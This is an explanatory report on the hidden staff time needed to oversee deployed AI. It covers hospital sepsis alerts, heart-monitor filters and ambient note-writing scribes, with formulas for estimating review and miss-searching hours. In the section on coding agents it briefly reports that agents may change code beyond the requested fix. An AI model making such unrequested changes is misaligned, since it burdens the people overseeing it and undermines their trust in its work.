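# The labour cost of overseeing deployed AI, and who pays it

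## What oversight work is and why budgets miss it

Hospitals, offices and software teams now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems every day, for example to warn nurses about patients in danger or to draft a doctor's notes. Oversight work is all the human work that keeps a deployed AI system safe and useful. People have to check what the system flags or writes, look for the errors it let through, and keep it accurate as patients, equipment and rules change. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that supplies it, though some deployers build their own. Most of the measured evidence on oversight work comes from hospitals.

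### A week with a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection. It is treatable but hard to diagnose, and early treatment matters a great deal. On 5 November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina switched on Sepsis Watch, a program its staff had built. Every hour it estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, and every five minutes it checks whether any patient already meets the criteria for the condition. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built and staffed the program. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 15 of the nurses and emergency doctors who worked with it. Together, the two papers give enough detail to reconstruct an ordinary week in the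 program's first months.

The alerts go to a rapid response nurse, a critical-care nurse who helps patients across the hospital when they suddenly get worse. The designers put a nurse between the program and the doctors because an earlier alert system at Duke had worn out the staff who received its warnings without improving outcomes. The nurse carries a tablet for a 12-hour shift and then hands it to the next nurse, so there are 14 shifts a week. On an average day, about 14 patients meet the sepsis criteria and about seven are at high risk, which adds up to close to 150 patients a week if the two groups do not overlap.

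For each of them, the nurse opens the medical record, reads the complaint, history, test results and staff notes, and phones the emergency doctor in charge. Nurses save up calls about patients in the same area and avoid phoning just before a shift change. If the doctor is busy resuscitating someone, it may take an hour or two to get through. When the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse writes a note in the record and checks whether the patient gets the recommended tests and antibiotics on time. The calls also take up the doctor's time, and one doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow".

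Other people work on the program without seeing its patients. The project team sends a weekly report to the nurses and to a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders. Technical staff have one page that tracks the data link to the medical records and another that shows daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Over the six-month pilot the system was available 99.34% of the time. It was unavailable for about 29 hours because of patching, outages and stale data. The committee also decides on changes. In January 2019 the team released a new version with longer comment fields and a marker for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given. Some changes reduced the work. After the interviews, for example, the team stopped requiring a call when the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

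One emergency doctor remembered at least two patients who ended up in intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and did not know how the program had missed them. To find out, someone would have to go back through the records and reconstruct what information the model had at the time. Neither paper describes a standing routine for doing that.

Duke's experience is not unusual. Joshi and colleagues questioned 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres about their sepsis alerts and found that introducing the alerts was complex and took a lot of resources, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

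The week at Duke includes three kinds of oversight work, and each grows with a different factor. Review means checking one alert, draft or decision, before or after anyone acts on it. The nurse's chart reading and the doctor's minutes on the phone are both review, which increases with the number of alerts.

Finding and investigating misses is harder to see, because no alert prompts it. A miss is a case the system should have flagged but didn't, or an error in its output that nobody caught. An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania reminds cancer doctors to talk with patients about end-of-life wishes. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that during the covid-19 pandemic the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, and failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Only a routine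 technical check revealed the decline.

This loss of accuracy after deployment, when patients, data, equipment or practice change, is called drift. It is one reason for upkeep, the recurring work on the system as a whole: monitoring, repeat testing, updates, training, protocol changes and eventually retirement. Much of this work has to happen whether the system handles a hundred patients a week or a thousand. The same article reports that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

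### How accuracy turns into work

How much review a system creates and how many cases it misses depend on three numbers. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not flag. A false positive is a flagged case that does not have the condition.

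In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used commercial sepsis alert at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, the base rate was 4.1%, the sensitivity 60% and the specificity 83%. For 1,000 patients, these rates give the following results.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
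| Flagged | 25 | 163 (false positives) | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 (misses) | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Of the 188 flagged patients, 25 have sepsis, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 13%. Staff must therefore review just under eight alerts to find one true case, a figure known as the number needed to evaluate (1 divided by the PPV). The 16 missed cases are among 812 unflagged patients, about one in 50, so searching for them by hand would mean opening more than four times as many records as reviewing the alerts. The table also makes the system look somewhat better by leaving out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. They are excluded because the vendor advises against relying on scores from that period.

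Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the Michigan numbers, the true alerts come to 0.60 × 0.041, or 0.025, and the false ones to 0.17 × 0.959, or 0.163. If the same system ran with the same accuracy on a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, it would still flag about 179 patients in 1,000, so the review work would hardly change. But only 12 of them would have sepsis, so staff would have to check about 15 alerts to find one case.

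When a condition is rare, most positive results are false, even from an excellent test. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test detected almost every infection and was wrong about only 0.5% of uninfected people. But only about two in 10,000 women like her had the virus, so her chance of being infected was around 4%. Small differences in specificity therefore greatly affect workload. At a base rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% halves the share of positive results that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV), from about 66% to 33%.

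This is also why the accuracy figure in a sales brochure is a poor guide to staffing. The figure is usually the C-statistic, the probability that the system scores a patient with the condition higher than a patient without it. It does not depend on the base rate. In one of the paper's illustrations, a score with a C-statistic of 0.93 requires nine evaluations per true case, while a score with 0.88 requires three. At the chosen settings, the first catches 85% of cases and the second 70%, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the first, but it would need to know about the extra work.

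### Observed work, labour value and cash cost

Multiplying the number of alerts by the minutes each one takes gives the hours spent on them, but not what those hours cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three levels: observed work, which is the tasks people do; labour value, which is what their time is worth, including what they could have done with it instead; and cash cost, which is the money the organisation spends.

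Sepsis Watch illustrates the difference. Suppose each of the 150 patients a week takes a nurse ten minutes, and an hour of a nurse's time is worth $60 (the ten minutes and the $60 are invented). The observed work is then 25 hours a week, and its labour value is $1,500. The cash cost may well be zero, because the nurses were already on shift and fitted Sepsis Watch around their other duties.

The work still takes staff time away from other tasks. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that studying the alerts was preferable to turning, lifting and cleaning patients. Those patients still needed turning, so either a colleague had to do it or they had to wait.

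According to Wang and Wang, saved time counts as a budget saving only if it changes overtime, staffing, throughput or some other resource that the hospital can release or redeploy. The same rule applies to added time. In the invented example, 25 hours spread over 14 shifts is less than two hours a shift. The hospital pays overtime if those hours push a nurse's other work past the end of the shift. Otherwise they don't appear in the budget, although together they make up more than half of a full-time job. They might become a paid post once one nurse has to cover several emergency departments (Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two more in June 2019). Changes in throughput affect income. A clinic loses revenue if it sees fewer patients because its doctors are checking drafts, and gains some if it uses saved time to see more.

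A comparison of costs and benefits therefore has to use the same measure for both, either the value of labour or cash. A business case that prices the doctor's saved minutes at the doctor's wage but counts only the licence fee as a cost mixes the two, and will nearly always favour the system. A Taiwanese study in Wang and Wang's review avoided this mistake. It estimated that an AI tool for nursing handovers saved 474 to 981 hours a month across three hospitals and put a value on that time, but did not treat the value as money saved. The tool's running costs of $1,871 to $2,464 a month were actual payments.

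Wang and Wang searched for reports on AI in hospital administration and coordination, such as documentation, scheduling and patient flow. (A sepsis alert falls outside that scope, but the three levels apply to it too.) They ended up with 23 records. Fifteen describe actual deployments, which form 12 deployment clusters because some hospitals produced two reports. The other eight provide background.

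Researchers have documented the existence of oversight work far better than its cost in money. All 12 clusters contain observed work, but only one, the Taiwanese, puts a labour value on it. Only two contain any information on cash, and in both it is partial. The work also does not always grow. In a controlled study at a German eye clinic, documentation became more efficient with AI, and revisions did not increase significantly compared with the group that worked without it.

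All 12 clusters were bound to contain observed work, because Wang and Wang admitted a report only if it described some activity after deployment and identified who carried it out. They chose the studies purposively, to examine burdens, and they say that the frequencies cannot show how common such burdens are. They did not register their criteria in advance, revised the selection along the way (the first version had 18 records), and kept no complete list of what the searches returned. Most of the hospitals are large and many are academic. In some cases, nobody could separate the work due to AI from the work due to a larger digital project.

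The scarcity of cost data is harder to explain by how the reports were selected, because they were chosen for dealing with the burden of running AI and still only one team had put a price on the hours. A hospital can use the review as a list of tasks to look for, but not as a source for a cost figure.

### Why nobody counts the hours

Budgets miss oversight work partly because hospitals measure what a system produces. Of the eight measures in Duke's weekly report, four concerned the flow of patients through the program, such as the number of new patients a day, and four concerned whether patients got the recommended treatment within three hours. The committee used the patient numbers to make sure that one nurse could handle the load, but none of the measures tracked the time a nurse spent. Sendak and colleagues estimate that it took about 8,000 staff hours, not counting trainees, to get Sepsis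 Watch into use, but they don't estimate the hours needed to run it.

An opinion brief in HealthManagement (2026) argues more generally that dashboards track AI output but omit the checking that makes it usable, and that workload models leave out this checking too. The argument closely fits the Duke report, but it is the author's own framework. According to the brief, nobody had yet published a direct measurement of this burden as a separate operating cost in clinical settings.

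The work also tends to fall to people who already have other jobs. At Duke, it fell to rapid response nurses with patients elsewhere in the hospital, emergency doctors and committee members. Each gave up a little time, and no one added a budget line for it. Some of the work hardly looks like work on an AI system. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study of Sepsis Watch, uses the term "repair work" for what the nurses did to make the program fit into the hospital. The nurses had to work out how to bring a risk score to a doctor who outranked them and had not asked for it. This tact helped make the alerts useful, but a time sheet would record only a short phone call. The study describes such work as often hidden and undervalued.

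Donovan, Abell and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision support systems*, reviewed the costs of introducing hospital software that advises clinicians, much of it simpler than today's AI. Wang and Wang report that labour was the largest category. It is also the cost most likely to go unrecorded, because existing staff absorb the work into their jobs.

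Most economic studies do not correct for this. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues examined 117 economic evaluations of medical AI in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the evaluations reported savings or good value for money. Only 28% included implementation costs, the costs of getting a system into use, and 57% reported operating costs. The share that priced oversight is probably lower than 57%, because operating costs also include licence fees and server bills.

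Some of the gap arises because 63% of the evaluations studied tools at an early stage of development, before there was a routine service in which staff hours could be recorded. This explains the omission, but it doesn't make the results more useful to a hospital about to buy.

Two other reviews support this, though they may well include some of the same studies. A 2025 review of 48 evaluations, *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, rated 45% of the 40 that relied on modelling at high risk of bias because they omitted costs. Only 17% of the 48 dealt with the training physicians would need. The 2026 review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found 53 records on economics or value, only four of them formal economic evaluations. Reported returns often left out implementation and operating costs, and some reflected higher revenue rather than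 greater efficiency. Many of the favourable verdicts might hold even with the missing hours counted, but without a record of those hours, no one can tell which.

People tended to overlook this work long before hospital AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the human operator still leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has planned or provided support for. They usually include monitoring, which people do badly. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. They also include the hard cases, yet automating the easy parts of the job removes the practice and running knowledge of the process that the operator needs when something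 goes wrong. Anyone estimating oversight work therefore risks error by assuming that the remaining cases will take as long as the average case did before automation.

The problem Bainbridge described is more likely where alerts are rare, or where people must notice something the system missed with nothing to prompt them. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. She also noted that frequent alarms keep operators experienced, and the Duke nurses dealt with about ten alerts a shift, which is enough to stay in practice.

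## Estimating the time spent reviewing alerts and drafts

A hospital that has not yet switched on an alert system has no alerts to count, but it can estimate how many to expect. It needs the number of cases the system will screen, the base rate, and the system's sensitivity and specificity:

reviews = cases × [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The sum in brackets, true alerts plus false positives, is the same as in the PPV formula. Multiplying the result by the minutes per review and dividing by 60 gives the hours spent reviewing.

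### The same alert at four health systems

The sepsis alert that Wong and colleagues tested is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to its vendor, Epic Systems, 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. To compare four health systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. The table applies the formula to 10,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at each system and assumes that one review takes five minutes.

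| Health system | Base rate | Specificity | Flagged patients | False positives among them | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 1,876 | 1,630 | 156 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 1,507 | 1,123 | 126 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 789 | 579 | 66 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 501 | 393 | 42 |

Staff at Michigan would need 156 hours for these reviews, and staff at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, would need 42. Judging by the periods the study covered, both handle close to 100,000 encounters a year, so Michigan would need about 30 hours of review a week and MetroHealth about eight. These results are approximate because the study rounds specificity to the nearest whole percentage. For MetroHealth's 42-hour estimate, that rounding alone means the true figure could be anywhere from 38 to 46 hours.

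The gap comes mainly from patients without sepsis, of whom the model flags 17% at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. The base rate explains little of the gap, because it hardly changes the number of alerts. If MetroHealth had Michigan's specificity but kept its own base rate, it would have 1,777 flagged patients, almost as many as Michigan.

Both organisations had tuned the model on their own past patients, so a lack of local adjustment doesn't explain the difference. Wong and colleagues suggest several other reasons. The Michigan hospital is a tertiary centre, which takes complicated cases, and only 39% of its sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth. The model is probably better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops on the ward. To catch 60% of cases at Michigan, the researchers had to lower the threshold to a score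 of 14, while at MetroHealth 35 was enough. A lower threshold also flags many people who are ill with something else. Michigan's patients also stay longer, so the model scores them more often, with a median of 93 scores per patient compared with 11 at MetroHealth. A single score above the threshold is enough to flag a patient.

Michigan does get more for its hours. The model finds 246 sepsis patients per 10,000 encounters there and 108 at MetroHealth, so the review time for each true alert is about 38 minutes at one and 23 at the other. That is a much smaller gap than the one in total hours. (Neither figure includes any time spent looking for the 40% of sepsis patients whom the alert misses.)

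### Counting patients and counting alerts

The table counts each flagged patient once, however many alerts that patient sets off. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold as a separate alert. With this method, the number of alerts for each correct one depends on how soon sepsis has to follow for an alert to be correct. There are four to eight if sepsis can begin at any point in the stay, 21 to 35 if it has to begin within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 if it has to begin within four hours.

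The time limit affects how many alerts count as correct, but not how many alerts staff receive. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version of the Epic model raised an alert in 7,183 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Over the whole hospital encounter, 31.4% of those alerts were correct, but only 7.6%, or one in 13, were correct within six hours. A hospital that uses the alert to put patients on a watch list can reasonably judge it over the whole stay, but one that expects a doctor to start treatment straight away needs the shorter limit. Some of the correct alerts were also of little use, because in half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

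Repeat alerts change the workload. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals, near Boston, in two ways. The first used a single score for each patient, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. This gave six false alerts for every true one. The second went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The C-statistic, on which 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.86 with the first method and 0.62 with the second.

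The patient-by-patient method makes the model look better than it is in use, partly because it ignores false alerts from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. It also gives the model fewer chances to be wrong about patients without sepsis, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the chosen time windows.

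Hospitals often limit repeat alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the share that were correct stayed low. The same mute did worse at Tufts, where the C-statistic dropped to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which then mutes the alerts closer to when treatment would help.

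The figure of 0.53 is probably too pessimistic for most hospitals that use the model. Tufts tested it without local tuning, and the locally tuned models in the four-system study did much better when judged score by score (0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour limit). The harm from muting also depends on what happens after the first alert. Muting a second alert may do no harm if the nurse is still monitoring the patient, but if the nurse has closed the first alert and moved on, the hospital has saved a few minutes and may have lost the useful warning. An estimate that relies on muting to reduce the hours should therefore include some time for following up patients after their first alert.

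### When AI removes alerts

A sepsis alert gives staff something new to check, but AI can also remove some alerts from a stream that staff already review.

An insertable cardiac monitor is an implanted device that checks for abnormal heart rhythms and sends recordings to a clinic. Many of these recordings need no action. Medtronic added an AI filter to one of its monitors. The filter re-examines recordings that the device has marked as atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) or as a pause in the heartbeat, and holds back those it classifies as false. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) compared this monitor with others, using data on 19,320 patients at 140 US clinics. It scaled the results to a clinic with 600 patients, which would receive 5,078 alerts a year that needed no action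 with the other monitors and 2,110 with the filtered one. Staff time spent on these alerts would fall from 956 hours a year to 397, a difference of almost 11 hours a week.

Dividing the hours by the alerts gives 11.3 minutes per alert in both groups because the researchers calculated the hours by multiplying the number of alerts by that figure. They took it from an earlier stopwatch study, *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients* (Seiler, Biundo and colleagues, 2021), and nobody timed the staff in these clinics. The hours fell by 58.5% because the alerts did, so the drop is not separate evidence that staff had more time. A monitoring company, Octagos Health, had dismissed these alerts before they reached a clinician. The 956 hours are what a clinic would have spent if it had done that work itself.

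Medtronic paid the article's open-access fee, and two of its authors are Medtronic employees and shareholders. Two others own shares in Octagos Health. Medtronic staff also co-wrote the stopwatch study. These ties are a reason to look closely at the choice of comparison, though they don't make the alert counts wrong. The ordinary monitors came from four manufacturers. Boston Scientific's produced 7,907 needless alerts a year per 600 patients, which raises the average. Medtronic's own monitors without the filter produced 4,295. Compared with those, the filter roughly halves the alerts and saves an estimated 412 hours. The groups contained different patients, and the analysis did not adjust for that.

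Even so, a reduction of about half is large, and it held against every manufacturer in the comparison. The financial saving is less certain. Katapadi and colleagues report savings of $29,470 a year, but this is the value of the staff time saved, at $52.71 an hour, rather than a cash saving.

### Drafts that someone has to read

An alert system flags only a minority of cases, but reviewers may need to read every draft that a drafting system produces. If so, the formula simplifies to the number of drafts multiplied by the minutes spent reviewing each one, and accuracy affects only the time per draft.

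The main example is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. During a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 of these drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 of the drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not part of the doctor's plan. Nothing distinguishes such drafts from the rest, so physicians have to read about 19 drafts for each one they find, a figure equivalent to the number needed to evaluate for an alert. The physicians judged the severity of errors in notes from their own visits, and another group might have put the figure higher or lower.

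It is harder to find out how long clinicians take to read and correct drafts. Hospitals store both the draft and the signed note, so researchers can easily compare the two, and several teams have. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine (UCI Health) and found 1,804 edits (556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements), or about nine per note. Most edits concerned medical content. Of the changed passages, 40% involved a test, procedure or order, 30% a symptom and 27% a medication, while changes of style or tone were rare.

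Guo and colleagues did not measure review time or claim to, and multiplying their edit count by a fixed number of seconds per edit would not give a reliable estimate. The sample included only notes that someone had edited, so nine edits per note is too high for all notes. The edits also differ enormously in effort. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg, which takes a few keystrokes but may have meant looking up the prescription. Deleting a rambling paragraph changes far more text but takes a second. The biggest problem is that edit counts don't capture time spent reading. A physician who studies a draft for three minutes and finds nothing wrong makes no edits.

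A larger sample does not solve this problem. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers 62,811 sections of notes, in which clinicians had deleted 216,199 sentences and added 165,939. These counts show that heavy editing is common, but they don't measure how long it took, so a clinic could not use them to plan staffing.

Some of the work happens before there is a draft to edit. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 UCI Health clinicians who used an AI scribe. Many had changed how they spoke during visits so that the software would pick up what they needed. When a patient pointed to a rash, clinicians said aloud which arm it was on. Some described each step of an examination as they did it, or repeated the whole plan at the end. This takes time during the visit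 that editing logs don't record. The interviews also suggest that better transcription would remove only part of the editing. Clinicians corrected mistakes, such as a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's own, but they also added details that insurers require, changed firm diagnoses to likely ones for legal protection, and shortened text they found too wordy. They would have had to think about some of this even if they had written the notes themselves.

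*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) used computer logs from 14 emergency departments at Inova, a health system in Virginia, to measure how long each note was open for active editing, from the first keystroke after the draft existed until the clinician signed it. Among 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with the AI scribe and some without, the median was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, so using typing as a stand-in for time would have suggested a saving that the measured times did not show.

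The log stops counting when the keyboard and mouse have been still for more than a minute, so it can miss time a clinician spends reading carefully. It also leaves out the time spent writing or dictating the first version of an ordinary note, so the comparison cannot show whether scribes save time overall.

Figures from other settings are very different. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, notes that few studies measure the editing burden, and cites simulated visits in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Editing 1,000 notes would take 75 hours at 4.5 minutes each and 320 hours at 19.2 minutes each. The gap comes partly from real differences between a simulation and an emergency department, and partly from what each study counted as editing. A hospital that relies on one of these figures could misjudge its own editing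 time by a factor of four.

Averages also hide large differences between clinicians. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed 9% of the words in the typical draft, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited. Twenty-eight changed their drafts so much that they were probably restructuring them entirely, and four accepted theirs almost unchanged. Specialty did not clearly explain these differences. A hospital that times only the handful of enthusiasts who volunteer for a pilot may get an average that fits few of their colleagues.

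A low editing time can also mean that nobody read the draft. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. Some of those drafts surely needed no changes, but the logs don't show whether physicians read them before signing. An estimate of how long proper review takes should include only the drafts that were read.

### Checking the work of coding agents

The estimate for a drafted note assumes one round of review, but people who ask the AI to correct its own output have to check it again. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors editing AI-written answers to patients' questions took about 50 seconds to correct an answer by hand and about 85 seconds when they told the AI what to change. The second method took longer because they had to think of the instruction and then check the new version. It was also new to them, so practice might narrow the gap.

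Software developers face the same problem with much longer texts. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a programming task, changing files and running programs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents at work. Each time an agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to go through all the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. The number of reviews is therefore the number of tasks multiplied by the average number of attempts per task. If an agent typically needs three attempts, an estimate based on one review per task could be far too low, though the later reviews may go faster.

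The developers did more than check finished code. Before giving an agent any work, some wrote standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete, and they kept revising these. That time counts as upkeep. Developers also planned the work with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces, partly so that the results would be easier and quicker to check. This planning counts as time spent requesting the work, but an estimate can easily omit it because it looks like ordinary software engineering. Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked.

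How closely the developers checked code depended on what it was for. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent run freely on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. To estimate its review time, an organisation should therefore group its tasks by how much a mistake would matter and time each group separately.

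Many developers had also found ways to avoid reading everything. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some skimmed the changes, and some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the programming language. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, because reviewing everything thoroughly would take too long. That may be true, but anyone timing these reviews will measure how long the shortcuts take. If the organisation's rules require a full reading, either the estimate has to use the time for a full reading or the rules have to change.

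The study did not measure how many hours the developers spent reviewing. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the results were easy to check at the end. When agents work for hours on a single job, people may have to check progress along the way, and the final review will cover far more code.

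### Common errors in the estimate

Many estimates begin with the vendor's accuracy figure, which can mislead even when it is correct. Epic reported a C-statistic between 0.83 and 0.86 for its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92, so the vendor's claim held up well. But if MetroHealth had used Michigan's specificity, it would have budgeted 148 hours per 10,000 encounters instead of 42, and the vendor's figure would not have shown that this was too high.

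In tests on recordings that experts had labelled, the heart monitors' filter removed 88% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and 97% of those for pauses, while keeping at least 99% of the true ones. In the clinics, needless alerts were only 50% to 73% lower than with other manufacturers' monitors, depending on the manufacturer. One likely reason is that many needless alerts correctly report a rhythm problem that the clinic already knows about and is treating, so a filter for false alerts would not remove them. A clinic that had planned for a 90% reduction would have had too few staff to review the alerts.

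A silent trial avoids this error. At Tufts, the sepsis model ran for eleven weeks without showing its scores to anyone treating patients. Such a trial lets a hospital count the alerts from its own patients before any nurse spends time on them. The formula can still help estimate how that count would change with a different base rate or threshold.

The second error is to count flagged patients instead of the alerts staff will receive. Michigan's figures give a rough idea of the difference. If each of 10,000 patients had the median 93 scores, and 4% of scores passed the threshold (the rate the study found among patients without sepsis), about 37,000 scores would pass it, compared with 1,876 flagged patients. At five minutes each, reviewing the scores would take about 3,100 hours, and reviewing each flagged patient once would take 156. No hospital would do 3,100 hours of review, which is why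 hospitals mute alerts and why nurses start ignoring them when hospitals don't. The real workload lies somewhere between the two figures, depending on the muting rule and on whether a second look at the same patient takes as long as the first. A silent trial should therefore count the alerts that would remain under the muting rule the hospital intends to use.

People usually guess how many minutes a review takes, and the five minutes in the table is also a guess. At Michigan, each additional minute per review adds 31 hours per 10,000 encounters. If a review took 11.3 minutes, as in the American heart-monitor clinics, the total would be 353 hours instead of 156.

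Seiler and colleagues had an observer spend five working days at each of 11 clinics, timing every task with a stopwatch. Reviewing one transmission could involve up to 17 steps, including opening the software, writing up the result, scheduling a follow-up and sending information for billing. People who guess how long a review takes tend to think of the moment of judgement and forget the other steps. Few reviews include every step, so the researchers weighted each step by how often it occurred.

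Even a well-measured figure may not apply to another workplace. A heart-monitor alert that needed no action took 11.3 minutes in the United States and 8.0 in Europe. With the European figure, the filter's estimated saving would have been about 396 hours a year instead of 559. Alerts that did need action took longer, 17.3 minutes in the United States and 20.3 in Europe. For sepsis alerts, the extra time spent on true alerts adds little because there are so few of them. If each true alert at Michigan took 50% longer than a false one, the total would rise by only ten hours. The total therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to dismiss a false alert. A hospital of Michigan's size would flag about 360 patients in a week, enough for one observer to measure that time.

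## Estimating the time spent finding and investigating missed cases

The system gives no alert when it misses a case, so staff can find misses only by searching the cases it did not flag or by waiting until a patient's outcome reveals the error. A hospital that does neither will record no misses, even if there are many.

### Searching the unflagged charts

For every 10,000 encounters at Michigan, the sepsis model leaves 8,124 unflagged, and 164 of those patients have sepsis, about one in 50. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per chart, twice the time assumed for an alert, because they must read the record of the whole stay. Finding one missed case would then take a little over eight hours, compared with 38 minutes to find one true case among the alerts. Reading all 8,124 charts would take 1,354 hours, almost nine times as long as reviewing the alerts.

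A hospital doesn't have to find every miss to learn how common they are. It can read a random sample of unflagged charts, and a standard formula gives the size of the sample:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of charts, p is the expected share of unflagged cases that have the condition, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate a miss rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the hospital needs 3,012 charts, or about 500 hours of reading. (A small hospital gets some relief. If it had only 8,124 unflagged charts in total, about 2,200 would be enough.)

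Those 500 hours give a fairly rough answer. A miss rate between 1.5% and 2.5% means the model's sensitivity is between 55% and 67%. A margin of one percentage point requires only 753 charts and 125 hours, but sensitivity could then be anywhere from 50% to 75%. If the model's sensitivity dropped from 60% to 43%, the miss rate would rise only from 2.0% to about 2.9%, and the smaller sample might well not show it. A team that reads just 100 charts should expect two misses but has a 13% chance of finding none, which could falsely reassure it.

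Misses take even longer to find where the condition is rarer. At MetroHealth, only about one in 130 unflagged patients has sepsis, so each miss would take 22 hours to find. Errors that physicians miss in AI-written drafts can also take a long time to find. In the Davis pilot, one draft in 19 contained a serious error before physicians corrected it. If physicians caught nine out of ten of these errors (an invented figure), about one signed note in 190 would still contain one, and a checker might need a recording of the visit to recognise it.

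### Cheaper searches and what they overlook

Most studies of sepsis alerts avoid reading charts on this scale. Researchers write a program that searches the records for signs of sepsis, such as test orders and antibiotics, and compare the results with the alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The researchers checked the program's accuracy by reviewing 35 charts, which would take about six hours at ten minutes each.

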